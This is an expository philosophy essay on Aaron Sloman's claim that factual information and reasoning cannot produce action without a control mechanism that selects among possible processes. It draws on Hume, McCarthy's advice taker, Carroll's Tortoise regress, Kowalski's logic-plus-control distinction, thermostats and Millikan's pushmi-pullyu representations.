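# Why an agent needs control and selection mechanisms as well as beliefs in order to act

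## What the claim says and what its terms mean

In philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a robot. An agent may need something besides knowledge before it does anything at all. Accounts of how agents work usually begin with knowledge, since an agent that knew nothing about its surroundings could hardly do anything useful in them. Philosophers have argued about whether knowledge is enough for action mainly in terms of reason and desire. Engineers face the same question whenever they build a machine that has to carry out a task by itself.

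In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman (2009) claims that no amount of factual information or skill at reasoning, planning, predicting and explaining is enough to make an animal or machine act. It will do nothing until some control mechanism selects among the processes that its information and abilities make possible. The claim covers every agent, natural or artificial, but does not specify what kind of control mechanism an agent has. Most of the article discusses one family of mechanisms, in which motives arise without serving any reward.

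Sloman offered the claim as a reading of David Hume's famous sentence "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", from *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Without trying to settle what Hume meant, Sloman argued that the sentence is obviously true on at least one interpretation, namely the claim about control mechanisms. His caution about Hume's meaning is reasonable, because scholars disagree about how far Hume was a "Humean" in the modern sense. *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* ends by excluding Hume from two of the present-day debates about motivation.

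Taken at face value, Hume's text goes much further than Sloman's. Hume set out to prove that reason alone never motivates the will and can never oppose a passion. On his account, when we expect pain or pleasure from an object, we feel an aversion or a propensity towards it. That emotion then extends to the object's causes and effects, which we discover by reasoning. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what the total will do for him when he pays a debt or goes to market. The arithmetic directs his action but does not supply the impulse to act. Hume concluded that only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and that a passion is unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false supposition or when we choose bad means of acting on it.

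Sloman's reading does not trace the impulse to pleasure and pain, leaves open whether reasoning can hold an impulse back, and drops the "ought". It also does not depend on passion in the ordinary sense of strong feeling. Hume himself used the word more broadly, to include calm desires such as the love of life and kindness to children, which cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. Sloman regarded it as a truism that intelligent action requires motivation and preferences, and he criticised colleagues who turned this into the claim that intelligence requires emotions.

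Sloman trained as a philosopher at Oxford, learned about artificial intelligence in 1969, and later held chairs in artificial intelligence and cognitive science at Sussex and then Birmingham. His claim comes from a "design-based" approach, in which he explains a mind by asking how one would build it. A designer states what the system must be able to do, proposes parts and connections that would do it, and works out what would change if a part were missing or different. This approach suits a claim about all agents, because any requirement that every working design must meet applies to both rats and robots. By thinking about designs, we can work out that something in an agent must do a certain job, but we need evidence from real animals to learn which part of a rat's brain does it, or how.

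### A rat at a junction

A rat stands where a maze divides into two arms. It knows from earlier runs that the left arm holds food with probability 0.8 and the right arm holds water with probability 0.6. It can go left, go right or stay where it is.

Suppose that the rat is also an excellent reasoner. It can work out that the left arm will be empty one time in five and the right arm two times in five, so in ten visits to each it would find food in the left arm about eight times and water in the right about six times. If the two supplies are independent, both arms are stocked at once with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and both are empty with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If the rat stays at the junction, it gets neither food nor water. None of these conclusions determines whether the rat goes left, goes right or stays where it is.

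A rat may stay at the junction because something in it has selected staying, for instance after it smells a cat, or because nothing in it has selected anything. An observer might see no difference, at least for a while. Sloman's claim that an agent without control does nothing is about the second case.

Adding that the rat is hungry may answer the question, but "hungry" can mean two things. It can mean that the rat's body is short of fuel, which is a fact like any other, or that the rat is disposed to go and eat. The definitions that follow keep these meanings separate.

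### The terms

*Factual information* is what a system stores about how things are, were or would be. It can be stored in any format, such as a sentence, a map, a table of probabilities or a pattern of connections between nerve cells. It can also be false. If an experimenter has permanently emptied the left arm without the rat knowing, the rat's figure of 0.8 is wrong, but it is still factual information because it concerns how things are. Factual information also includes information about the rat itself, such as that it last ate a day ago.

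A system is *reasoning* when it derives further information from what it has stored. The sums about the two arms are reasoning, and so are predictions and plans. A plan here is a description of a series of steps and the result they would bring (left at the junction, straight on to the end, food), and a system can hold that description without carrying it out. Together, the two definitions are close to what Hume's later *Dissertation on the Passions* calls reason "in a strict sense", the judgment of truth and falsehood.

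A *control mechanism* is a part of a system that starts, steers, changes or stops processes inside or outside the system. The nerve circuits that start the rat's legs moving are one example. Whatever makes the rat stop sniffing the floor and begin to compare the arms is another, because comparing is also something the rat does. A system may contain many control mechanisms that act at the same time, and it need not have a central commander.

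*Selection* is the step by which one of several possible processes goes ahead and the others do not. It does not require comparing the options and picking the best, though the word suggests this in everyday English. An internal coin toss would select an arm for the rat, and so would a fixed bias to the left.

The rat may also have a *motive*, which is a specification of something to be done, achieved, kept or prevented, and which tends to influence what the system does. "Get food" and "keep away from the cat" are both motives. The rat needs no words for them, and the definition does not require it to feel anything. The definition says "tends to" because motives compete. A rat can have a motive to eat and a motive to drink at the same moment, but it cannot walk down both arms of the maze at once. The definition also separates two meanings of "hungry": that the rat's body is short of fuel,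 and that the rat has the motive "get food". The rat may hold factual information about the first, but the motive is not a report about its body or the maze and cannot be true or false in the way a report can.

A *reflex* links a trigger directly to a response, with no motive in between. It is thus a simple kind of control mechanism.

### Three theses

We can use these terms to distinguish three claims that are easily confused, labelled here for convenience the "mechanism thesis", the "motive thesis" and the "Humean thesis". Philosophers who write about motivation draw these distinctions in several ways. Each thesis is stronger than the one before it, because it keeps the earlier requirement and adds another.

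The *mechanism thesis* is Sloman's claim that there is no action without some mechanism that selects, whether or not that mechanism uses motives. Under the thesis, a store of factual information and the ability to reason from it do not by themselves amount to such a mechanism. The thesis requires little else, so even a poor design can satisfy it. For example, an engineer could build a robot rat that turns towards whichever arm has the larger stored number, regardless of what the number stands for. If the number were 0.8 for the left arm and 0.6 for the right, the robot would go left every time, even if its battery were full and it badly needed coolant from the right.

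According to the *motive thesis*, every action other than a reflex requires a motive. On this view, a real rat does not set off to the left unless it has a motive for doing so, such as getting food or exploring. Sloman assumed only that control works through motives in at least some cases.

The mechanism thesis does not by itself establish the motive thesis. Holton, in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, notes for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how philosophers made a similar step. They started from the idea that an agent with nothing but beliefs would not move, and concluded that it must have desires too. If beliefs are insufficient, then an agent that moves must have something else as well, but showing that this is a desire takes a further argument.

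The knee-jerk reflex shows why the motive thesis covers only action beyond reflexes. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the muscle at the front of the thigh stretches. Sensory nerves carry a signal to the spinal cord, and motor nerves there make the muscle contract, so the lower leg kicks. The patient has no motive to kick and may be trying to keep still, so a motive thesis without exceptions would fail here. Sloman treated the reflex as an exception to Hume, but it fits the mechanism thesis because the circuit through the spinal cord is itself a control mechanism, and its wiring determines that the leg kicks rather than bends or hangs still.

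Hume's defenders can fairly reply that he wrote about actions "of the will", and a knee jerk is not one of those. If "action" covers only what an agent does intentionally, reflexes are not an exception to his claim. Sloman needed a wider sense of the word because he wanted to discuss insects, people and machines in the same terms.

The robot that follows the larger number is harder to classify than the knee-jerk reflex. It compares two stored quantities before it moves, which is more than a tapped tendon does, but nothing in it specifies a result to be achieved. One could call its rule an elaborate reflex, which would save the motive thesis but make it claim less, since a great deal of behaviour might then count as reflex. One could instead call the rule a motive, but that stretches the definition. How much the motive thesis claims therefore depends partly on where one draws the line around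 reflexes, a problem the mechanism thesis does not have.

The *Humean thesis*, the strongest of the three, is that no belief, not even a belief about what is good, can motivate without a separate desire. "Separate" means that the belief did not produce the desire by itself, and that the desire, or another desire from which it derives, already existed.

Sloman's article quotes an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* that illustrates the difference. A woman believes that an antibiotic will cure a certain infection. The belief may move her to take the drug if she thinks she is infected and either wants to get well or judges that, for her own sake, she ought to do something about the infection. Without any such addition, the belief seems to have no motivational effect. Sloman could cite this last point in his favor, but the example also allows a judgment about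 what she ought to do to move her, with no mention of a desire. A supporter of the Humean thesis has to say that the judgment moves her only if she also has a relevant desire, perhaps a general desire for her own good. An opponent can accept the example as it stands. Kant was an opponent in this sense because, on Holton's summary, he thought that the judgment that an action is morally right could by itself motivate a person to do it.

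A philosopher can also accept the motive thesis and reject the Humean one. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, an overview of the topic in an online index of philosophy, describes philosophers who hold that nobody performs an action intentionally without a desire to perform it, but that a belief can create the desire. On this view, someone's belief that giving $200 to Oxfam is a moral obligation can directly produce a desire to give the money, without an earlier desire to do whatever morality requires. The person then has a motive, as the motive thesis requires, but not one separate from the belief.

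Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore who defends a Humean theory, includes the distinction in his definition. The first part of his theory is that action requires a desire, and requires no mental states other than a desire and a means-end belief, which is a belief that doing one thing will bring about another. The second part is that reasoning can change a desire, as its conclusion, only if a desire was among its premises. The donor who reasons from a bare belief about obligation to a new desire meets the first part's demand for a desire, but the second part rules out this reasoning. Sinhababu counts anyone who rejects either part as an anti-Humean.

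According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Humean view is probably still dominant, although a number of prominent philosophers reject it. Sloman's claim is compatible with both positions. An agent with a mechanism that turned judgments about what is good directly into movement, with no desire in between, would refute the Humean thesis but satisfy Sloman's claim.

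## Why facts and inference alone select no action

Sloman treated his claim as nearly obvious, but it rests on an argument, and someone might reject any of the steps. We can call it "the inertness argument", since it is meant to show that information and inference are inert by themselves.

1. A body of factual information is compatible with many courses of action.
2. Inference from that information yields only more information.
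3. An agent's body cannot carry out all of those courses at once.
4. So something other than a further item of information must settle which course goes ahead.

### Testing the premises

Information is "compatible" with a course of action if it does not rule that course out. For example, if the rat at the junction knows that a wall closes the right arm, its information rules out walking to the end of that arm. In an extreme case the facts leave only one course, as when a rat slides down a smooth chute, and nothing has to be selected. But sliding down a chute happens to the rat and is not an action. An agent that can act can normally also refrain, so at least two courses are open to it.

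If rats are deterministic systems, a physicist who knew the state of every nerve cell in a rat could in principle predict that it will turn left. The prediction succeeds because those facts include a description of the rat's control mechanisms. But the mechanisms themselves move the rat, and a description of them does not produce movement on its own. Suppose that an engineer copies the whole description into the memory of a robot whose motors are disconnected. The robot can now derive that the rat will turn left, but it stands still.

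The premise that inference yields only more information follows from the definition of reasoning above, so anyone who rejects it must want a wider definition. Aristotle, for example, held that the conclusion of practical reasoning is an action. The computer scientist Jon Doyle, in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (1988), counted changes in an agent's desires and intentions as reasoning, along with changes in its beliefs. Under Doyle's definition, reasoning can end in a new intention, and the premise is false. This does not help an agent that has only information, because Doyle's reasoner already has desires and intentions, and its intentions and plans govern how it reasons. An agent therefore still needs something that selects, even if some of the selecting counts as reasoning.

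A body can carry out some actions together but not others. The rat can sniff while it walks, but it cannot walk down both arms at once. A computer can run many processes side by side. The limits of the body explain why animals have to choose between actions. An agent whose possible actions were all compatible would not have to choose between them, but it would still need something to start them.

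The conclusion also allows the "something other than a further item of information" to lie outside the agent. For example, a gust of wind could push a light robot into the left arm. To reach Sloman's claim that an agent needs a control mechanism of its own, we have to add that a process is an agent's action only if some part of the agent starts or steers it. Few people would deny this assumption about action, but the numbered premises do not establish it.

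### Two selectors for the same knowledge

From the two probabilities in its memory, the rat can work out what each course would bring.

| Course | Chance of finding food | Chance of finding water |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.8 | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 0.6 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

If the two supplies are independent, the rat can also derive that the maze has food but no water with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and water but no food with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Visiting both arms in turn would turn up at least one of the two with probability 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. The rat could keep deriving results indefinitely, and each would describe the maze or the outcome of a course of action.

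Suppose an engineer builds two robot rats and gives them both this knowledge. One robot has a part that finds the highest number in the food column and starts the matching course of action, so it goes left. The other has a part that does the same with the water column, so it goes right. The robots have the same information and neither has made a mistake in reasoning, yet they go in opposite directions. A third robot, with a part that starts the course with the lowest total, would stay at the junction.

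The robots go different ways because their selectors differ, not because the one that goes left has an extra piece of information, such as that food matters more than water. If we write "I need food more than I need water" into both stores, the robot with the water selector still goes right, because its selector reads only the water column. The engineer could rebuild that selector so that the new sentence made a difference, but she would then be changing the selector as well as the store.

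Even a sentence that recommends an action, such as "I should go left", will not make a robot move if the robot has no selector for its movements. With that sentence in its store, the robot can infer, for instance, that it should not go right, but it remains at the junction. Adding "I should do whatever I believe I should do" only allows it to derive "I should go left" a second time.

A stored sentence of the form "I should do X" leads to movement once an engineer adds a part that searches for such sentences and starts X. Without changing the sentence, she could instead have added a part that prints it on a screen, or one that starts the opposite action.

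An agent still needs a mechanism to move it even if a genuine judgment about what to do has to move whoever makes it, at least a little. On that view, the robot without a selector would not really judge that it should go left, but would merely store the words. A genuine judgment would then differ from stored words by its effect on the agent, so an agent that makes such judgments must already have something in it that produces the effect.

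### The advice taker

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program called the "advice taker" that would act on its own conclusions. He presented the proposal, *Programs with Common Sense*, at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958 and published it in 1959. In a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy and Minsky described the advice taker as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. McCarthy hoped people could improve its behaviour by telling it things, without rewriting it.

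His main example is a man sitting at his desk at home who wants to go to the airport. The program starts with sentences stating that the man is at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and the home and the airport are in the same county. Other sentences give the conditions under which he can walk or drive from one place to another. The program can derive from these that the man would get to the airport if he walked to his car and then drove.

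The proof goes further with the sentence that the man wants to be at the airport and a rule that, roughly, allows the program to derive "do the first step" whenever a series of steps would achieve a result the man wants. The proof ends with the line "do(go(desk, car, walking))".

So far the program has only added sentences to its store, even though the last one is an instruction. McCarthy specified separately that when the program deduces an imperative sentence, it takes the corresponding action. Without this rule, the program could complete the same proof from the same premises and then do nothing. Likewise, a student can check the proof on paper without carrying out the instruction.

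The sentence about what the man wants also affects the program's behavior only through the rule that uses it and the part of the program that carries out the result. If an engineer replaced "want" with "dread" throughout, including in the rule that produces "do" sentences, the program would behave exactly as before.

### Why another premise does not help

One might still hope to do without the part that carries out conclusions, by finding a premise strong enough to do its job. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), described what happens when someone tries the same thing with a rule of inference. His dialogue is about belief and not action. It starts from two premises and a conclusion taken from Euclid's geometry:

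- (A) If two things both equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both equal a third length.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles answers that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise replies that this is a further claim, "If A and B are true, Z must be true", which someone might not yet have accepted. It agrees to accept the claim if Achilles writes it in his notebook as another premise, C.

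Achilles now has three premises and expects the Tortoise to accept Z. The Tortoise points out that he is relying on another claim, "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true". Achilles writes this down as D. He then needs E, which states that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

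Achilles went wrong when he agreed to write down C. Z already follows from A and B, so C does not make the argument any stronger. The Tortoise lacks the step from premises to conclusion. A computer takes that step with a procedure that looks for a sentence P together with a sentence "if P, then Q" and writes Q into the store. Logicians call the corresponding rule *modus ponens*. If we replace the procedure with a stored description of the rule, the computer has one more sentence but no procedure for using it.

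Pascal Engel's *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise* (2005) sorts the lessons philosophers have drawn from the dialogue into at least four kinds. The most common is that we must not confuse a premise with a rule of inference, and the regress cannot start if we keep them apart. Another, which Engel traces to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is that knowing a rule of inference is practical knowledge, like knowing how to swim, and not knowledge that something is true.

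Engel is most interested in what makes a mind draw a conclusion. He distinguishes three questions: whether A and B imply Z, whether someone with good reasons to believe A and B can reasonably believe Z, and what moves that person to believe Z. We can answer yes to the first two without answering the third. This supports the inertness argument, because even a change of belief requires more than premises that imply the new belief.

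Max Black, whom Engel also discusses, thought that the Tortoise's position makes no sense, because someone who claims to accept "P" and "if P, then Q" but does not accept Q either has not understood the premises or is not sincere. If Black is right, no mind could grasp conditional information without being disposed to draw conclusions from it. This is compatible with Sloman's claim, because a disposition to infer is already a form of control. It is also only a disposition to form beliefs, so it does not make anyone act, for example by walking to the left.

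### A Tortoise that has to choose its lunch

*Practical Tortoise Raising* (1995), which the philosopher Simon Blackburn wrote for the centenary of Carroll's dialogue, applies the regress to action. In Engel's account of the example, the Tortoise accepts that it prefers lettuce to souvlaki and that the time to decide has come. The expected conclusion is "Let me choose to eat lettuce rather than souvlaki", but the Tortoise does not choose. If we add that preferring lettuce is right, good, desirable or rational, the Tortoise can accept each addition and still not act.

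Having a preference is different from accepting a report of it. A Tortoise that prefers lettuce to souvlaki tends to take the lettuce when offered both, and needs no further premise. A Tortoise that merely accepts "I prefer lettuce to souvlaki" has information about itself, which might be false, and it can still fail to take the lettuce. Blackburn's regress concerns the report, and it arises for the same reason that the robot fails to act on "I should go left".

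Blackburn drew the Humean conclusion that deliberation can determine the will only with the help of a "brute extra", which he described as "something that is not under the control of fact and reason". The regress does show that something other than another premise is necessary, but not that this extra must be beyond the control of fact and reason. A rat may tend to turn left because it found food there on many earlier runs, in which case the facts have shaped its tendency. The extra could also be a mechanism that turns the judgment "it is right to eat lettuce" directly into eating lettuce. A supporter of the Humean thesis would have to rule out such a mechanism, and the regress gives no reason to do so.

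Carroll's original case makes it harder to reach the Humean conclusion that Blackburn's Tortoise needs a desire to choose lettuce. Carroll's Tortoise also needs something more than the premises it accepts in order to believe Z, but most people would not say that we need a desire every time we accept an obvious consequence of our beliefs. If a habit of inference can be enough for Carroll's Tortoise, then we need another argument to show that Blackburn's Tortoise needs a desire.

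Philosophers known as logical expressivists accept the parallel but draw the opposite lesson. They hold that knowing *modus ponens* is itself a "pro-attitude", a favourable attitude towards drawing certain conclusions from certain premises. They argue that no other view can stop Carroll's regress. Corine Besson (2019) rejects that argument in *Logical Expressivism and Carroll's Regress*. The procedure that writes Q into a computer's store also seems to count against the argument, since it ends the regress and we have no obvious reason to think the computer has a favourable attitude.

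### Reasoning is an activity too

A mind that reasons cannot be completely inactive, although the examples so far may suggest otherwise. A rat that works out the chance of finding both arms stocked is doing something, since its brain passes through a series of states, which takes time and energy. Carroll's Tortoise listens, accepts hypotheticals and dictates them to Achilles. If reasoning is an activity, a reasoner is never inert, and Sloman's description of a system that reasons well but does nothing seems to contradict itself.

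We can answer this objection by distinguishing an inference, as logicians study it, from the activity of inferring. Doyle, following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, points out that a proof is a structure outside time, whereas constructing one is an activity. The relation between A, B and Z held before anyone thought about triangles, and it does not cause anyone to think of Z. The objection is right that every reasoner is active, but the premises and the relations between them do not explain the activity.

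Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, drew a similar distinction in *Algorithm = Logic + Control* (1979). A logic program is a collection of logical statements, and a computer answers questions by drawing inferences from them. Kowalski divided an algorithm into a logic component, which is the knowledge used to solve a problem, and a control component, which is the strategy for using that knowledge, such as the order in which the computer tries the statements.

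A small example shows how much can depend on control. Suppose that a program contains four statements about the maze:

- *The chain rule*: food is reachable from a place if that place adjoins another place from which food is reachable.
- *The food fact*: food is reachable from the left arm.
- *The way in*: the junction adjoins the left arm.
- *The way back*: the left arm adjoins the junction.

We ask whether food is reachable from the junction. The program works backwards from the question and tries the statements in a fixed order. When it finds one that fits, it follows that statement as far as it leads before trying another.

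Suppose the program tries the food fact before the chain rule. The food fact is about the left arm, so it does not answer a question about the junction. The program then tries the chain rule and finds that the junction adjoins the left arm, so it must now check whether food is reachable from the left arm. The food fact directly establishes this, and the program reports that food is reachable.

Now suppose the program tries the chain rule before the food fact. As before, the chain rule turns the question about the junction into a question about the left arm. But the program then applies the chain rule again. Because the left arm adjoins the junction, this leads back to the original question of whether food is reachable from the junction. The program repeats this loop until someone stops it or it runs out of memory.

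The same conclusions follow from the four statements in either order. Kowalski held that the logic component determines what an algorithm means and that control affects only its efficiency. A search that never ends is the extreme case of inefficiency, and for anyone waiting at the junction it is as bad as having no answer. If the program instead took every line of search one step further before taking any of them two steps further, it would find the answer whichever statement came first.

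We could try to fix the looping program by adding a statement such as "Use the food fact before the chain rule". As with the Tortoise's extra premises, this would help only if part of the program read the statement and reordered the search accordingly.

Control matters more in larger problems, because a reasoner can nearly always draw more than one inference. Doyle notes that the number of possible reasoning paths grows exponentially with their length. If five inferences were available at every step, there would be 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, different ten-step paths. The inertness argument thus applies to reasoning itself, because premises allow many next steps but do not determine which one the reasoner takes. A reasoner with limited time cannot take them all, and even a program that drew every possible conclusion would have to draw them in some order.

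Doyle proposed that an agent should govern its reasoning as it governs its other actions, ideally by choosing the steps with the highest expected utility, a measure of how desirable the likely results are. But an agent cannot choose every step by calculation, because each calculation consists of further steps, so at some point it has to run a procedure that it did not choose by reasoning. Doyle thought that this ideal would require far too much information and computation, and he allowed for fixed "laws of thought" that produce some reasoning automatically.

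A system can control which inferences it makes and still be unable to select a movement. A program that proves theorems selects among inferences, but it can't turn left unless something connects its conclusions to a mechanism for moving. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie described an animal with this problem when he charged that Edward Tolman's theory of learning left the rat buried in thought, unable to move from a junction in the maze.

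Sloman's claim therefore rests on the contrast between a stored item's *content*, which is what the item is about, and its *causal role*, which is what produces the item in a system and what it produces there in turn. The contrast is not between thinking and moving, since both are activities that need control. "I should go left" has the same content in a robot that carries it out and in one that prints it, but a different causal role. Black's point about conditionals suggests that content and causal role may not be wholly independent, because an item might not count as meaning "if" unless it led to suitable inferences. Even so, the content of "food is probably in the left arm" does not determine whether the item will start a walk, start a calculation or stay in memory unused.

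This distinction does not require an agent to keep its information in one part and its control in another. In the robot that turns towards the larger stored number, the figure 0.8 records how often the left arm holds food and also helps to start the turn. It helps to start the turn because a circuit compares the two numbers and drives the wheels. If the engineer cuts that circuit, the figure stays in memory and is just as accurate, but the robot no longer turns.

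## Informational states and control states

We cannot identify an agent's beliefs and desires by their content alone, because what a stored item is about does not determine what it does in the agent. In *The Mind as a Control System* (1993), Sloman classified internal states by their causal role instead. In engineering, a control system is a device that measures something and adjusts its own activity in response, as an autopilot does. Sloman had previously thought of the mind as a computational system, but he found the word "computation" ambiguous and too closely tied to algorithms.

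Sloman thought it more useful to describe a mind as having many substates that exist at the same time and can change separately than to describe it by a single total state, like the positions and velocities of all the planets in the solar system. Suppose a woman driving home knows the road is wet and wants to reach the chemist before it closes. If the road dries, she updates her information about it but still wants to reach the chemist. If she remembers that she already has the medicine at home, she no longer wants to go there, but she knows as much about the road as before. Substates also change in number and structure, for instance when she learns a new route, so a fixed list of numerical quantities does not describe them well.

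### Four kinds of substate

A *belief-like* state changes with whatever it is about, and it starts major new processes only together with desire-like states. For example, a driver's information about the road changes as the road's condition changes, and it makes her brake earlier only because she also wants to avoid a crash.

A *desire-like* state tends to start, maintain, change or end processes. The driver's wish to reach the chemist makes her leave her usual route, and makes her look for another street when roadworks block the one she chose. Once she has the medicine, the wish stops affecting where she drives.

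An *imagination-like* state can have the same structure as a belief-like state, but it does not update to match the agent's surroundings, and the agent does not rely on it as a record of how things are. At a red light, the driver may picture her kitchen painted yellow, and she does not need to correct that picture when she gets home and sees white walls.

A *plan-like* state specifies a series of steps and, once activated, produces them in order. McCarthy's advice taker worked out a journey to the airport, but that journey is plan-like only in a system that can carry out the steps.

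Sloman used the terms "belief-like" and "desire-like" because a simple machine can have states that play only part of the causal role of a belief or a desire.

### A thermostat set to 20 degrees

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes, and a knob determines how far the strip must bend to switch a heater on or off. The thermostat's only belief-like state is the curvature of the strip, which is its temperature reading, and its only desire-like state is the position of the knob.

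Suppose the knob is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. The reading is 3 degrees below the setting, so the heater runs. We can stop the heater while the room stays at 17 degrees, either by holding a lamp near the strip until the reading rises to 21 or by turning the knob down to 16. The lamp changes the belief-like state, which is now wrong by 4 degrees. Turning the knob changes the desire-like state and leaves the reading correct.

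If we take the lamp away, the strip cools, the reading returns to 17 and the heater comes on again. No such process corrects the knob, which stays at 16 whatever the temperature of the room. (If we left the lamp in place, and it always added 4 degrees, the thermostat would keep the room at 16, just as it does with the knob at 16, so behaviour does not always reveal which of the two states has changed.)

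The heater responds to the difference between the setting and the reading, so we can't identify the desire-like state as the one that switches the heater on. A reading that falls by 3 degrees has the same immediate effect as a setting that rises by 3 degrees. The two states differ in what happens afterwards. While the heater runs, the room warms up and the reading rises with it from 17 to 20, where the heater stops. The setting stays at 20 throughout, and the room and the reading change to match it.

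A thermostat cannot detect its own errors because it has nothing to compare its temperature-sensing strip with. If a nearby lamp warms the strip, the thermostat leaves the room cold. An engineer could add a second sensor on the far wall and a circuit that reports a fault when one sensor reads 21 and the other 17, but the circuit would need more information to identify which reading was wrong. A thermostat also cannot change its own setting, and it has no states that resemble imagination or plans.

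### Shared sensors, shared limbs and control of control

Two thermostats in separate rooms, each with its own sensor and heater, need not affect each other. Sloman then considered systems in which many control processes share the same sensors and moving parts, sometimes at once and sometimes in turn. Animals are like this. A rat uses the same eyes to find food, watch for cats and guide its feet.

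When several goals share a sensor, one belief-like state can serve them all. The thermostat's reading serves only one setting, but a rat that sees a gap in a wall can use this information to reach food, escape from a cat or find a place to sleep. The agent must also control the shared sensor, because a rat that turns its head to sniff at one arm of a maze learns less about the other. Goals that share limbs compete to use them, as they do in the rat at the junction.

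Sloman then considered control states that act on other control states. A simple case is a clock that lowers a thermostat's setting to 16 every night. Similarly, a smoker's desire to give up acts on her desire for a cigarette, for instance by making her avoid the places where she most wants one. Long-lasting attitudes and traits mostly work indirectly like this. A generous man, for example, tends to form a desire to help when he learns that a neighbour is in trouble.

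Once a system can change its own settings, we cannot identify its desire-like states as those that only an outsider can adjust. Hunger, for example, rises as the body runs short of fuel, much as a thermostat's reading falls when the room cools. It counts as desire-like because it also makes the animal look for food, and because eating removes the shortage.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually separate beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*, an idea they trace to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe imagined a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists include butter but the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing his list, but the shopper cannot, because his mistake is in what he bought. A belief resembles the detective's list because it needs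 correcting when it disagrees with the world, whereas a desire resembles the shopper's list because the person who has it tries to change the world to match it.

This explanation relies on the idea of a mistake, but someone building or studying an agent needs to know what happens inside it. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), the philosopher Michael Smith described direction of fit in terms of dispositions, as a step in his argument for the Humean thesis. Roughly, a belief that something is true tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not. A desire for something to be true tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to make it true. A woman who believes that her bicycle is in the shed will normally stop believing it when she sees the empty shed. If she wants the bicycle to be there, she will still want this, and may go and fetch it.

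David Sobel and David Copp objected in *Against Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire* (2001) that some desires disappear and some beliefs persist in the face of contrary evidence. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win but stops caring when she sees it losing. A dogmatic person keeps believing something despite clear evidence against it. The word "perceives" in Smith's account is also a problem. If perceiving that the shed is empty includes believing it, the account uses belief to explain belief. If it means only that the shed looks empty, many ordinary beliefs survive contrary appearances. A straight stick looks bent when it is half under water, but most people still believe it is straight.

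Sloman's definition easily covers the fan because it does not require a desire-like state to last. It is enough that she buys tickets and shouts at the referee while she wants her team to win. Dogmatic beliefs are harder for the definition to cover. Suppose a man believes his failing business is sound, whatever his accountant shows him. Like other beliefs, his leads to action only in combination with a desire. He borrows money because he also wants the business to grow. But his belief does not change with the state of the business, so it fails the other half of the definition. The thermostat raises the same problem while the lamp is next to it. The strip no longer follows the temperature of the room, but we still count its curvature as a reading because we know what the strip is for.

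To apply the definition to animals, we therefore need an account of what a state is for when nobody designed it. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses the notion of a *proper function*. Roughly, the proper function of a type of thing is whatever things of that type have done that explains why more of them continue to be produced. A thing may seldom perform its proper function. For example, the function of the eyeblink reflex is to keep things out of the eye, even though it may go off uselessly many times for each time it does so.

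On Millikan's account, the function of a desire is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about what it specifies. Even the desire to square the circle has this function, although nobody can satisfy it. A belief can successfully guide the mechanisms that use it only if the world is a certain way. For instance, the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help someone stay dry, in the way such beliefs normally help, only if the umbrella is there. Similarly, the businessman's belief would help him get what he wants, in the normal way, only if the business were sound, so it is still a belief, though one that has gone wrong.

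### The hen's food call

In Millikan's version of Anscombe's example, the same grocery list could be used as a shopping list or as an inventory of what is in the bag. She argues that some representations describe the world and direct action at once, and calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to it. The call directs the chicks, because its function is to make them come and eat. It also describes where food is, because it can do them good only if there is food where the hen is. Millikan assumes that bringing the chicks to the food is the only effect for which natural selection has favoured the call. She also assumes that the call leads directly to walking, without the chick forming a belief that there is food over there, retrieving a desire to eat, and inferring that it should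 go. Where the hen finds food determines where the chicks walk.

In Millikan's view, the call is more primitive than either a description or an instruction, so it isn't simply the two joined by "and". An animal has to combine a pure description with a goal, or a pure goal with facts, before it can use either, and this requires some capacity for practical inference. A chick doesn't need that capacity to simply walk towards the call.

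We can alter a thermostat's reading without touching its setting, but no one can change where the call locates the food without also changing where it sends the chicks. In Sloman's terms, the chick's response to the call is a single substate that both represents where the food is and directs the chick there. These two functions would have begun to separate if a well-fed chick ignored the call, or if a chick remembered the place and went back later when it was hungry. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real chicks do either.

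The call's effect still depends on a mechanism in the chick that connects hearing the call with walking towards it. A cat that hears the same call may also come, but to catch the chicks.

Millikan thinks that people use such representations too. An adult who tells a child "No Johnny, we don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing what people do and telling him what to do. An intention probably also has both roles. A woman who intends to spend Friday in Leeds will buy a ticket, and will treat her absence as a fact when a friend suggests lunch that day. Unlike the chick, she can separate the two roles when she needs to. If her employer is sending her to Leeds, for example, she can believe that she will be there while wishing that she could stay at home.

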